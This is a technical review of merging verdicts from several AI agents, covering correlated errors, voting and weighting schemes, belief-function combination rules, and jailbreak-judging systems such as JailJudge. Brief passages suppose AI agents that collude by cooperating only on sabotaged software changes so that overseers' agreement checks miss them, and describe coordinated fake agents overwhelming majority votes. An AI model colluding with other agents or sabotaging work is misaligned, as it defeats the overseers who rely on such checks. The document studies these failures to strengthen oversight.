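| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

Reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 helps less than reducing each model's error rate from 20% to 15%. Gorbett and colleagues measured the same drop in correlation when they paired models from different families instead of from the same family. They tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets, using simple classifiers to extract each model's verdict from its internal activity. False agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a different classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. An overseer who replaces an accurate second agent with a less accurate one from another company may therefore be worse off.

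Gorbett and colleagues also offer a test that needs no answer key. The overseer asks each agent about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, for example "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". An agent that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two agents each accept both, they must have made the same mistake. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models agreed on in their written answers was false, and the test gave lower bounds of 2% to 11%. The test misses errors when agents accept the false claim and reject the true one, so a good result doesn't show that their agreement is trustworthy.

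### What does the average correlation leave out?

An average correlation describes pairs of agents, but someone overseeing three or more agents also needs to know how often all of them fail at once. The next table shows two ways three agents might answer four yes-or-no questions.

| Question | Wrong agents, pattern A | Wrong agents, pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 1 and 2 |
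| 3 | 2 | 1 and 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 and 3 |

In both patterns, each agent is wrong on two questions, and each pair of agents is wrong together on one. Every correlation is zero, so the formula gives three effective votes in both cases. Yet the majority is right on three questions in pattern A and only one in pattern B. All three agents are wrong together only in pattern A.

Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs of agents cannot determine how often all the agents in a group are wrong at once. If all the agents are wrong on a share β of questions, any method that chooses one of their answers can be right on at most a share 1 − β. This limit does not apply to an overseer who rejects every answer and investigates.

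Chen measured β across 67 models from 21 providers. On 330 mathematics problems, every model got the same 17 wrong (5.2%), more than twice the rate a standard statistical model predicts from the correlations between pairs of models. A perfect way of choosing among the models would have solved the other 94.8%, compared with 83.6% for the best single model.

How often all the models fail together also depends on the form of the question. When 79 graduate-level science questions were multiple-choice, at least one model answered each correctly. When Chen removed the options, every model failed on the same 10 questions. With a few options and dozens of models, some model will usually pick the right one, perhaps by luck. Likewise, if an overseer asks agents to choose between "safe", "faulty" and "malicious", at least one report will often be right, but the overseer won't know which.

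On an easier set of questions, Chen tried four programs that pick a model for each question, and none captured more than 9% of the gain possible from always picking the right one. Across all 455 teams of three from a group of 15 models, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the team's best member on hard questions, and 2 points less accurate on easier ones. Diversity did help when the models were about equally accurate, with three different models beating three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points.

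### Can a better voting rule correct for shared errors?

A majority vote counts every agent equally. If an overseer knew how reliable each agent was, giving the better ones more weight would help, but that usually requires an answer key. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates reliability from the answers alone. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
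2. Estimate each agent's reliability from how often it matches those answers.
3. Count the votes again, giving more weight to the agents that seem reliable.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the answers stop changing.

Judging agents' reliability by how much they agree works well if they make independent errors, because they will then agree mainly when they are right. If many agents are copies of one model, they also agree when they are wrong, so the method overestimates their reliability.

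*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) shows the problem using 13 agents that run on five base models. The agents answered 160 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Six agents used Llama 3.2 and were right on 43% to 49% of the questions. Four used Qwen 2.5 and were right on 76% to 83%. The other three each used a different model and were right on 61% to 63%. The Dawid-Skene method ranked the six Llama agents as the most reliable, although they were the least accurate. Its answers matched the most common Llama answer on 98.8% of the questions. It was right on 50.0% of the questions, compared with 62.4% for a simple majority vote.

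Berti-Equille's own method, BP-TD, adds a correction for such groups:

1. Put agents that share a base model in one group. If the base models are unknown, group agents that give the same answer unusually often.
2. Divide one vote equally among the members of each group. Each Llama agent gets one sixth of a vote, each Qwen agent a quarter, and the others one vote each.
3. Add up these votes to get a first estimate of each answer.
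4. Estimate each agent's reliability from its agreement with the current answers, count again using both the group weights and the reliabilities, and repeat.

In a simplified version of the later counts, an agent with weight w and reliability r adds w × log(r) to the score of the answer it chose and w × log[(1 − r) / (V − 1)] to the score of each other answer, where V is the number of options. The answer with the highest score wins.

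Suppose all six Llama agents choose answer A, the four Qwen agents and one other agent choose B, and the last two choose C and D. A majority vote selects A by six votes to five. After the division, A has one vote, B has two, and C and D have one each, so B wins.

The next table compares the methods on four sets of questions. SciQ and ARC contain school science questions, and TruthfulQA includes popular misconceptions as wrong answers.

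| Method | MMLU | SciQ | TruthfulQA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 62.4% | 96.9% | 65.0% | 84.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 50.0% | 96.9% | 55.1% | 84.0% |
| BP-TD, grouped by base model | 71.6% | 97.6% | 58.6% | 87.9% |
| Best single agent, chosen with an answer key | 82.3% | 97.6% | 80.1% | 90.5% |

On MMLU, BP-TD raised accuracy from 62.4% to 71.6% without using any known answers. This was its only statistically significant gain over majority vote. In a larger test of 10,000 MMLU questions, the gain shrank to 3.3 percentage points but was still significant.

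Almost all the improvement came from dividing the votes. Stopping after step 3 gave an accuracy of 71.7%, slightly better than the full method. Without the group weights, repeating step 4 reduced accuracy to 51.3%, because the large Llama group again seemed reliable. The repeated steps are useful mainly for ranking the agents. With groups based on agreement, BP-TD's reliability ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the agents' true ranking on MMLU, compared with −0.62 for Dawid-Skene.

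### When does dividing the votes make things worse?

BP-TD did well on MMLU because the largest group was also the weakest. Berti-Equille tested this by forming hundreds of smaller teams from the same 13 agents. Among randomly chosen teams whose largest group was not the most accurate, dividing the votes beat a majority vote on MMLU in 98% of cases, with a median gain of 10 percentage points. Where the largest group was the most accurate, dividing the votes did worse than a majority vote in 84% of cases, with a median loss of 3 points.

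Adding copies of the best agent had a similar effect. With ten slightly altered copies, majority-vote accuracy rose from 61% to 81%, because the copies were usually right. BP-TD stayed at about 71%, since it counted all the copies as part of one group.

An overseer without an answer key cannot tell which situation applies. Berti-Equille tried two possible warning signs: how often the largest group agreed with the other agents, and how often BP-TD changed the majority's answer. Across all the teams, neither predicted much better than chance whether dividing the votes would help.

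In another test, which was closer to an attack, Berti-Equille added artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answer to each ARC question. The accuracy of majority vote collapsed once they outnumbered the other agents. When the artificial agents were known to share a base model, BP-TD counted them as one vote and stayed about 86% accurate however many there were. When their base model was hidden, BP-TD could still group them by their agreement, and its accuracy was about 72%. A version that looked for shared *mistakes* was only 46% accurate, because it judged what was a mistake from the current answers, which the artificial agents controlled.

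These agents were easy to detect because they agreed on every question. A group that cooperated only on the few software changes containing sabotage would be much harder to find. If such changes made up 1% of the total, cooperating on them would raise the group's overall agreement by at most one percentage point. Records of which model each agent runs on are therefore more useful than patterns of agreement, provided the agents cannot alter the records.

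### Why did Kohli find so little benefit?

Kohli also tested whether better aggregation could make up for shared errors, and found that it mostly could not. On the first set of sentence pairs, the Dawid-Skene method was right on 70.7% and weighting judges by their known accuracy was right on 72.2%, compared with 72.0% for majority vote. Across all four tasks, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between what the panel achieved and what independent judges would achieve. A third method, which chose weights to reduce correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than majority vote on another task.

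Kohli's result differs from Berti-Equille's mainly because the agents were different. Kohli's nine judges were nine different models, with no more than two from any family, and their error rates on the first task ranged only from 28% to 36%. There was no large group of weak copies to correct for, and models from different families shared almost as many errors as models from the same family. Berti-Equille's team of agents included six running its weakest model, and accuracy across the team ranged from 43% to 83%. Dividing the votes corrected for the six copies but not for mistakes that all five base models shared.

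Kohli concludes that no weighting method can extract a third independent vote from such a panel. That goes further than the evidence, because the formula for effective votes assumes equal weights, and other weights could give a different result. Still, in all eight comparisons across the two studies, the best single agent did about as well as the combined answer or better.

Choosing that agent requires some known answers, but perhaps not many. With 20 checked MMLU questions, Berti-Equille could pick an agent that averaged 80.5% on the test, against 71.1% for BP-TD. On MMLU, ARC and TruthfulQA, picking an agent this way beat every method of combining answers in the study. On MMLU, even five checked questions were enough to beat BP-TD. Using so few answers to adjust the voting method was less effective.

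Twenty questions were enough because the agents differed so much. That many questions would not reliably separate judges as similar as Kohli's, but choosing the wrong one of such judges does little harm on ordinary questions. Rare sabotage could still go undetected, because so small a sample may contain none.

Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted answers to choose between voting rules, since no fixed rule worked best everywhere. When they tried this on eight collections of factual claims, with 100 checked examples each, their program chose a plain majority vote every time.

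An overseer who follows the best agent can still use the others to detect some of its mistakes. In the tests by Gorbett and colleagues that used the models' internal activity, disagreement with a second model exposed about 40% of the better model's mistakes. The overseer could then follow the best agent when the others agree and investigate when they don't, though this would miss most of its mistakes.

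## What happens to belief functions when the agents are not independent?

Dempster's rule multiplies the masses of two reports, which is correct only if the reports are independent. If nine agents relied on the same document, the rule counts that document nine times and turns a moderate belief into near certainty. Some other rules avoid this, but they give too little credit to agents that worked separately. The overseer can't tell from the reports alone whether the agents were independent.

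### What independence means in Dempster's rule

To merge two reports, the overseer needs not only their masses but also a joint probability J(B, C) for each pair of sets, that is, the chance that agent 1's evidence establishes B while agent 2's establishes C. Cattaneo, in *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources*, points out that many tables of joint probabilities fit the same two reports. The rows have to add up to agent 1's masses and the columns to agent 2's. Dempster's rule picks one of these tables:

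J(B, C) = m₁(B) × m₂(C)

With this choice, learning that one agent's evidence is sound does not change the chance that the other's is. Take the earlier pair of agents that each put 0.6 on "safe", with the rest on ignorance. The belief in "safe" is the chance that at least one of them has sound evidence, and it depends on how the two are related:

| Relationship between the agents' evidence | Both sound | Only one sound | Neither sound | Belief in "safe" |
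|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound or unsound together | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Independent | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Sound together as rarely as possible | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.00 |

AI agents that share a model, a prompt or a document probably fall between the first two rows. Dempster warned in 1967 that people whose opinions come from overlapping experiences are not independent sources.

Agents that agree on an answer are not necessarily dependent. Daniel imagines three people working out the weather in Brest on 1 April 1910. One has the previous day's forecast, another has a postcard sent from the town, and the third has a photograph in a journal. All three might arrive at the same masses for "sunny" even though their evidence is independent. Daniel gives this example because an anonymous reviewer had told him that two reports with equal masses must contain the same information.

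Agents that work separately are not necessarily independent either. In another of Daniel's examples, several sensors measure the same property of a product at the same time. No sensor affects another, but Daniel calls the resulting beliefs fully dependent because they all represent the same evidence. That is slightly too strong, since a second sensor protects against a fault in the first.

For example, suppose several agents read the same test log to judge whether a software change is safe. An agent's reading establishes that the change is safe only if the tests cover the changed code, which has probability 0.75, and the agent reads the log correctly, which has probability 0.8. Each agent therefore assigns a belief of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 to "safe". If the agents make their reading errors independently, the correct combined belief for two agents is 0.75 × (1 − 0.2²) = 0.72. For nine agents it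 is just under 0.75, which is the limit for any number of agents. Dempster's rule gives 0.84 for two agents and 0.9997 for nine.

When the overseer can identify what the agents share, the best remedy is to add it to the frame. Shafer required the frame to capture any relevant interaction between bodies of evidence. In his burglary example, if one piece of evidence suggests an inside job and another suggests a tall burglar, the frame has to include whether an insider could have used a stool. An overseer could likewise add "do the tests cover this code?" to the frame and count the answer once, no matter how many agents read the log.

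### How copies produce near certainty

Take the earlier report with 0.72 on "harmful", 0.18 on "not harmful" and 0.10 on ignorance. Here is what Dempster's rule gives when the overseer merges copies of this report as if they were independent:

| Number of copies | Harmful | Not harmful | Ignorance | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | – |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | almost 0 | 0.83 |

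In one report, "harmful" has a plausibility of 0.82 and "not harmful" 0.28, a ratio of about 3 to 1. Each copy multiplies the ratio by the same factor, so nine copies bring it to about 16,000 to 1. Nine independent reports with these masses would also produce a K of 0.83, so K can't be used to detect the problem.

Discounting each report doesn't solve the problem. If the overseer halves the trust in all nine agents, each report has only 0.36 of its mass on "harmful" and 0.55 on ignorance, but the merged belief in "harmful" still reaches 0.96.

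A more direct correction is to weaken the evidence in each report before merging. The 0.72 report is equivalent to two simpler pieces of evidence merged by Dempster's rule. One supports "harmful" and leaves a mass w on ignorance, and the other does the same for "not harmful":

w(harmful) = 0.10 / (0.72 + 0.10) = 0.122

w(not harmful) = 0.10 / (0.18 + 0.10) = 0.357

These numbers are evidence weights, written w. A *smaller* w means stronger evidence, and w = 1 means no evidence. Merging independent reports multiplies their weights, so merging nine copies of a report this way raises each of its weights to the ninth power.

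Kohli's panel of nine AI judges was worth only 2.18 effective votes. To scale the evidence down accordingly, the overseer raises the weights in each report to the power 2.18/9. Combining the nine reports then gives each original weight raised to the power 2.18, which is 0.010 for "harmful" and 0.106 for "not harmful". Recombining these gives 0.91 on "harmful", 0.08 on "not harmful" and 0.01 on ignorance.

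The 0.91 is only an illustration. The formula for effective votes describes how much the variance of an average shrinks, and nobody has shown that it applies to multiplied masses. The 2.18 also comes from only one panel and one task. Still, the drop from 0.9999 to 0.91 raises the chance of error from less than one in ten thousand to nearly one in ten.

### Keeping only the strongest evidence

Often the overseer suspects that agents share evidence but does not know how much. As Destercke and Dubois, in *Idempotent merging of Belief Functions*, explain, the usual requirement is then an idempotent rule, under which a copy changes nothing. Averaging is one such rule. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, proposed another, the *cautious rule*, which works as follows:

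1. Break each report into evidence weights, one for each set of answers other than the whole frame.
2. For each set, keep the smaller of the two weights, which is the stronger evidence.
3. Recombine the pieces with Dempster's rule.

Dempster's rule multiplies the two weights, w₁(A) × w₂(A), while the cautious rule takes the smaller, min[w₁(A), w₂(A)]. Copies of the 0.72 report have identical weights, so the cautious rule leaves both the 0.122 and the other weight unchanged. The result is still 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10, whether there are two copies or nine. The order of merging doesn't matter.

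Denœux justifies the cautious rule by arguing that if both sources are reliable, the merged report should be at least as informative as each source's report. The rule picks the least informative report that meets this condition, with informativeness measured by the weights.

The cautious rule gives no extra weight to agreement between independent agents. In the earlier example, nine agents with independent evidence each put 0.5 on "malicious", and Dempster's rule correctly gave 0.998. The cautious rule gives 0.5, so an overseer using it would miss a very strong case for blocking the change.

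In most real cases, agents share some of their evidence but not all of it. Suppose two agents read the same log, which supports "harmful" to degree 0.6, and each also runs its own test. The first agent's test supports "harmful" to degree 0.5 and the second's to degree 0.3, so the first agent reports a belief of 0.80 in "harmful" and the second reports 0.72. The correct combined belief counts the log and each test once, which gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.86. Dempster's rule counts the log twice and gives 0.94. The cautious rule gives 0.80 because it leaves out the second agent's test.

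An overseer who knows exactly what the log contributed can avoid both errors. Denœux describes an operation that removes a known piece of evidence by dividing by its weight. Here the two reports have weights of 0.20 and 0.28 and the log has a weight of 0.40, so the combined weight is 0.20 × 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.14, which again gives a belief of 0.86. *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007) develops a similar operation for subjective logic, a related theory described below.

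Denœux tested the cautious rule on simulated data with two classes and ten features. Nine of the features were equally correlated with one another, and the tenth was independent. He set the correlation to 0, 0.5 and 0.9, and classified 5,000 cases from each class at each level. Smets's version of Dempster's rule did better at 0, and the cautious rule did better at the other two levels. These results support choosing the rule based on the level of dependence, but an overseer would first have to know that level.

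Denœux also defined a family of rules between the cautious rule (s = 0) and multiplication (s = 1). At s = 0.01, two copies of the 0.72 report give 0.83, but nine give 0.997. Only the cautious rule is idempotent, so the others slow double counting but don't prevent it. The overseer could fit s to past cases, but would need more than a few. In Denœux's one-case demonstration, the fitted s was about 0.33 when the true value was 0.5.

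### Where the cautious rule still double-counts

The cautious rule compares weights only when they apply to exactly the same set of answers. Suppose two agents read the same log, and one reports 0.6 on "faulty" while the other reports 0.6 on "faulty or malicious", each assigning the remaining 0.4 to ignorance. Because the sets differ, the rule keeps both pieces of evidence in full, and belief in "faulty or malicious" rises to 0.84. Double counting returns only because the agents described the same finding at different levels of detail.

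The two software reviewers from the first example never put weight on the same set. Agent 1's weights are on {S} and {S, F}, and agent 2's are on {F} and {F, M}, so the cautious rule gives the same result as Dempster's rule, including the high conflict.

The rule also has trouble with some unusual reports. Suppose an agent puts 0.3 on {S, F}, 0.5 on {F, M} and 0.2 on ignorance. Ordinary evidence for those two sets would overlap and give {F} some support, but this report gives it none. To cancel that support, the decomposition gives {F} a weight of 1.75, which Smets interpreted as a "debt of belief". If the overseer merges this report with one of total ignorance, the rule keeps the smaller weight, 1, and the debt disappears. Belief in {F}, an ordinary fault, then rises from 0 to 0.43, although the second agent knew nothing. Denœux notes that most reports in practice avoid this problem, but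 a system should check for weights above 1.

Every report must also leave some mass on ignorance, or the weights are not properly defined. Denœux considers this reasonable because almost no evidence is conclusive. No coin is perfectly balanced, for example, so a report on a coin toss should put slightly less than 0.5 on each of heads and tails and leave the tiny remainder on ignorance. An agent that answers in plain probabilities does not meet this requirement.

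### Choosing the joint table with the least conflict

Cattaneo returns to the table of joint probabilities. If the sources are independent, he recommends Dempster's rule. If their dependence is unknown, he considers every table that fits the two reports and chooses the one with the least conflict. If several tables tie, he takes the one whose merged report is least specific, meaning that it has the largest value of

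sum of m(A) × log₂|A| over all non-empty sets A

where |A| is the number of answers in A. A computer can find the table by linear programming, a standard method for optimizing a sum under fixed totals.

For two copies of the 0.72 report, the best table pairs each set with itself. The conflict is 0, compared with 0.26 under Dempster's rule, and the report is unchanged. Choosing the best table also works for the two agents that described the same log at different levels of detail. When one report is a more specific version of the other, the result is the more specific report, so the belief that something is wrong stays at 0.6.

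Cattaneo proves that the least possible conflict is the largest value of Bel₁(A) − Pl₂(A) over all sets A. For the two software reviewers, the largest gap is for "safe", which has a belief of 0.6 for agent 1 and a plausibility of 0.3 for agent 2. The least conflict is therefore 0.30, down from 0.42, and the results are:

| Answer | Dempster's rule or the cautious rule | Cattaneo's rule |
|---|---|---|
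| Safe | 0.31 to 0.52 | 0.43 to 0.43 |
| Faulty | 0.41 to 0.69 | 0.29 to 0.57 |
| Malicious | 0 to 0.17 | 0 to 0.29 |

The interval for "safe" has no width, although neither agent was certain of its evidence. The rule reduces the conflict by pairing all of agent 2's ignorance with agent 1's finding of "safe". This assumes that whenever agent 2's evidence establishes nothing, agent 1's establishes safety, which is odd when the relationship between the agents is unknown.

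The effect is worse in a simpler case. If one agent puts 0.8 on "safe", another puts 0.8 on "not safe", and each leaves 0.2 on ignorance, Cattaneo's rule gives 0.5 to each answer and nothing to ignorance. Dempster's rule gives 0.44 to each and keeps 0.11 on ignorance. Cattaneo's rule is meant for doubtful sources, but here it produces the ambiguous 50% again. It is safer for agents that largely agree than for agents that contradict each other.

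The order of merging can also matter. If a second agent also puts 0.8 on "safe", merging the two "safe" reports first gives 0.50 for "safe", while merging the disagreeing pair first and then adding the second "safe" report gives 0.71. Cattaneo proves that no rule of this kind can be idempotent and also give the same result for any grouping of the reports. He suggests merging all the reports at once, but the joint table then grows quickly, and nine reports with three sets each need 19,683 cells.

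### Separate rules for independent and shared evidence

*Subjective logic*, which Audun Jøsang of the University of Oslo developed, leaves the choice to the user. It represents a report by its masses and a base rate, and calls the mass on the whole frame uncertainty. It also treats a report as a count of observations:

observations for A = 2 × m(A) / uncertainty

The 0.72 report is therefore equivalent to 14.4 observations of "harmful" and 3.6 of "not harmful". Jøsang (2018), in *Categories of Belief Fusion*, describes several ways to merge such counts:

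- *Cumulative fusion* adds the observations. It suits independent sources, such as separate fingerprint, voice and face sensors.
- *Averaging fusion* averages them. It suits sources that share their evidence, such as jurors who heard the same trial.
- *Weighted fusion* also averages them but gives more weight to sources with less uncertainty, so a source that knows nothing has no effect.

Averaging fusion and weighted fusion both leave the 0.72 report unchanged when merging copies of it. If one agent has nothing to report, however, averaging fusion lowers the belief in "harmful" to 0.65, while weighted fusion keeps it at 0.72, so an overseer should normally prefer weighted fusion.

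Unlike Dempster's rule, cumulative fusion never raises belief in "harmful" above 0.80, however many copies of the 0.72 report it combines, because only 80% of the observations support "harmful". Nine copies add up to 129.6 observations for "harmful" and 32.4 against, which gives 0.79 on "harmful", 0.20 on "not harmful" and 0.01 on ignorance. This limit would be right for estimating how often changes of some kind are harmful. But for a single change, nine independent reports that favor "harmful" should make harm much more likely than any one of them does.

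Jøsang nevertheless recommends cumulative fusion for witnesses who report whether they saw the accused at a crime scene, which is also a question about a single case. For some such questions, such as whether Oswald shot Kennedy, he then moves as much belief as possible to uncertainty without changing the overall probability. With a base rate of one half, this lowers the 0.79 to 0.59. An overseer who wants belief to build up when independent agents agree should therefore use Dempster's rule rather than cumulative fusion, despite the latter's name.

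Jøsang reserves an extended version of Dempster's rule for sources that are completely reliable and for combining preferences. In his example, two friends choosing a film have the same numbers as Zadeh's doctors. Each strongly prefers a different film and finds a third barely acceptable. The rule picks the third film, which is sensible because it is the only one both would watch.

*Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl, 2018) focuses on merging more than two reports. Averaging and weighted fusion need all the reports at once, because merging them one at a time gives the last one too much weight. A report with zero uncertainty counts as infinite evidence, which could cause division by zero in earlier formulas. The paper corrects those formulas, but when any report has zero uncertainty, the corrected cumulative and averaging rules discard every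 report that has some. One agent that assigns no mass to ignorance can therefore override eight careful ones, much like the veto under Dempster's rule.

### Can any of these rules detect a shared error?

The next table compares the methods on nine identical reports of 0.72.

| Method | Belief in "harmful" | What the overseer has to know about dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.9999 | That the agents are independent |
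| Dempster's rule with scaled weights | 0.91 | The effective number of votes on similar questions |
| Cumulative fusion | 0.79 | That the agents are independent |
| Averaging or weighted fusion | 0.72 | That the agents share their evidence |
| Cautious rule | 0.72 | Nothing |
| Cattaneo's rule | 0.72 | Nothing |

None of these rules can detect a shared error from the reports alone. Nine agents could submit exactly these reports after making nine separate checks or after all copying one mistaken document. Each rule receives the same numbers in both cases, so it must give the same result. The rules in the last three rows avoid exaggerating the mistake, but they still put 0.72 on the wrong answer.

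Information about dependence has to come from somewhere else. *Combining partially independent belief functions* (Chebbah, Martin and Ben Yaghlane, 2015) proposes a measure of how independent sources are and a combination rule that uses it. For AI agents, such a measure would need many past cases, and it could miss a document that the agents shared only in the current case. The overseer's record of which model each agent runs on should therefore also include the prompt, documents and tools behind each report.

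If the record is incomplete, the overseer can run both Dempster's rule and the cautious rule. If both lead to the same decision, the degree of dependence matters less. If the decisions differ, a check that uses different evidence might settle the question, but having another agent read the same document won't.

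## Have belief functions improved judgments merged from AI agents?

Several systems that use belief functions to merge AI judgments have beaten the methods they were compared with, but the tests rarely show that the belief functions were the reason, because most change the prompt, the number of agents and the combination method at once. In the few tests that isolate the masses or the combination rule, the gains are mostly between 1 and 6 percentage points. No study has compared several rules on the same reports while controlling for how much the agents had in common.

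### Three judges and a score out of ten

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce harmful content it would normally refuse. Anyone who tests a model against jailbreaks has to decide whether each of its answers is actually harmful. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *JAILJUDGE*, built an early system that uses Dempster's rule for this decision. It works as follows:

1. Three copies of GPT-4 read the prompt and the answer. Each gives its reasons and a score *s* from 1 (harmless) to 10 (seriously harmful).
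2. The system converts each score into masses.
3. Dempster's rule merges the three reports. The belief in "harmful", multiplied by 10, becomes the merged score.
4. Three more copies of GPT-4 vote on whether to accept the merged score, along with the reasons of the judge who came closest to it.
5. A last copy reads the votes and gives the final score. A score above 2 counts as harmful.

The masses in step 2 are:

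m(harmful) = 0.9 × s / 10

m(not harmful) = 0.9 × (1 − s / 10)

m(frame) = 0.1

A score of 8 therefore gives 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10, the masses from the earlier examples. Liu and colleagues say that harder cases involve more uncertainty, but they keep ignorance at 0.1 for every case. A judge that finds strong evidence both ways and a judge that cannot read the language might both give a score of 5, which would become masses of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The conversion loses the distinction between mixed and missing evidence before the reports are merged.

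The next table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged answers that were harmful) with recall (the share of harmful answers that the system flagged).

| Test set | One judge | Three judges, Dempster's rule | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 0.809 | 0.832 | 0.913 |
| JBB Behaviors | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Ten languages | 0.563 | 0.643 | 0.679 |
| WildTest | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.676 |

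The F1 of 0.611 is probably a mistake, because the precision and recall that Liu and colleagues report for that judge imply an F1 of 0.644. If 0.644 is correct, merging three judges slightly lowered F1 on WildTest.

On the main test set, GPT-4 scored 0.55 when the prompt asked only for a verdict and 0.81 when it asked for reasons and a score. Using three judges and Dempster's rule added 0.02, and the voters and the final judge added another 0.08. Dempster's rule can therefore account for only a small part of the total gain.

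Even the 0.02 may not come from Dempster's rule, because the version in the middle column also replaces one judge with three. Liu and colleagues call this version "voting", but according to their appendix it also merges the judges with evidence theory. They did not test a version that averaged the three scores or took a simple majority.

An average would have given different verdicts in some cases, partly because Dempster's rule changes what the cut-off of 2 means:

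| Three scores | Average | Merged by Dempster's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 3.0, harmful | 1.1, not harmful |
| 1, 1, 9 | 3.7, harmful | 1.7, not harmful |
| 1, 1, 10 | 4.0, harmful | 3.0, harmful |
| 7, 7, 7 | 7.0, harmful | 8.8, harmful |

A score of 3 from a single judge flags the answer, but a 3 from each of three judges does not, because the rule treats their scores as independent evidence for "not harmful". In effect, when the judges agree, the cut-off rises from 2 to about 3.6.

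A stricter cut-off normally raises precision and lowers recall. This happened on the ten-language test, where precision rose from 0.47 to 0.67 and recall fell from 0.70 to 0.62. One judge with a higher cut-off might have done as well. On the main test set, recall did not fall, so a stricter cut-off cannot fully explain the result.

The answer key is also biased toward GPT-4. Human annotators labelled each answer, and Liu and colleagues had them recheck only the labels that GPT-4 disagreed with. A mistake that both the annotators and GPT-4 made therefore stayed in the key, and a GPT-4 judge that repeated it was marked correct.

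### What happened in a rerun

Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, ran the same designs on two open-weight models as baselines for their own system. In CourtGuard, one agent argues that an answer is unsafe and another defends it, both citing a written policy. A judge then gives two scores from 1 to 3, and the system adds them up without using belief functions. These are the average F1 scores over eight datasets:

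| Method | Llama-3-70B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, basic prompt | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| One judge, asked for reasons | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Several judges voting | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Full JailJudge system | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| CourtGuard, two rounds of debate | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The full JailJudge system had beaten a single reasoning judge by 0.10 on its own main test set. In the rerun, it was 0.01 ahead with one model and 0.06 behind with the other. On a sample of JailJudge's data, Llama scored 0.89 as a single reasoning judge and 0.87 in the full system. The largest difference for Llama again came from asking for reasons, which hardly mattered for GPT-OSS.

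Suleymanov and colleagues describe the third method only as several agents that vote on safety, so the rerun may not have used Dempster's rule. It provides evidence about whether JailJudge's design works with other models, but little evidence about the rule.

### Masses that guide a debate

In a debate between AI agents, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. A model that started with the right answer may abandon it because the others disagree. *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents DEAR, a method that aims to prevent this by using belief functions to regulate which models read each other's answers.

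After each round, a program scores how similar each pair of responses is, from 0 to 1. Let e(i, j) be the similarity between models i and j, V the number of models, and E the sum of model i's similarities to the others. Model i's masses are:

mass on model j = e(i, j) / (V + E)

ignorance = V / (V + E)

With three models and similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, the masses are 0.18 and 0.14, which leaves 0.68 on ignorance. Even three identical responses would leave 0.60 on ignorance. The frame is a list of models to consult, so the masses do not measure support for any answer. Two models that make the same mistake tend to write similar responses and so put more mass on each other.

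One trained program uses these masses to choose which responses each model reads next. Dempster's rule then merges the model's masses with those of the models it will read. A second trained program uses the merged masses to set how random the model's next response will be. The final answer comes from a vote.

With GPT-4o-mini, DEAR averaged 65.1% on four sets of mathematics questions, compared with 56.9% for an ordinary debate. On four sets of other questions it averaged 75.0%, compared with 69.6%. Wu and colleagues also did what Liu and colleagues had not, and replaced Dempster's rule with an average:

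| Version | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | ARC-C | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw similarities, average | 92.0% | 64.0% | 91.0% | 42.0% |
| Raw similarities, Dempster's rule | 93.3% | 65.5% | 92.3% | 42.7% |
| Similarities turned into masses, Dempster's rule | 95.0% | 68.8% | 94.5% | 48.0% |

The first two columns cover school mathematics, the third school science, and the last graduate-level science. Dempster's rule beat averaging on all four sets, by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. That is 5, 6 and 5 more correct answers out of 400 on the first three sets, and 1 more out of 150 on the last. Chance could explain differences this small.

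Turning the similarities into masses helped more, by 1.7 to 5.3 points. The masses gave the trained programs no new information, because the formula computes them from the similarities alone, but they may have been easier to learn from. Wu and colleagues found that choosing which responses to read mattered most.

The debating models in this test were copies of GPT-4o-mini with different personas, so their errors were probably far from independent. In other tests, Wu and colleagues varied how different the models were, but only to compare DEAR with an ordinary debate. They did not check whether the advantage of Dempster's rule over averaging depends on how similar the models are.

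### Masses that guide questions

*INFOGATHERER* (2026) provides the clearest evidence for belief functions. It describes a system for answering incomplete medical and legal questions. The system looks up documents and asks the user follow-up questions until its confidence is high enough to answer.

A language model reads each relevant passage and assigns mass to the answers the passage supports. The mass may go to one answer, to a pair, or, if the passage is vague, to the whole frame. For example, a passage saying a symptom "may indicate" a disease would leave much of its mass on ignorance. The system merges the passages with Yager's rule, which moves conflicting mass to ignorance, and combines them all at once so their order doesn't matter. The model also turns each of the user's replies into masses.

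The system chooses the question whose reply it expects to shift the most mass from large sets of answers to smaller ones. Once little mass remains on large sets, it looks for questions that separate the leading answers. It converts the masses into probabilities by splitting each mass equally among the answers in its set. It gives an answer when that answer's probability reaches 0.85, and gives none if this hasn't happened after 15 questions.

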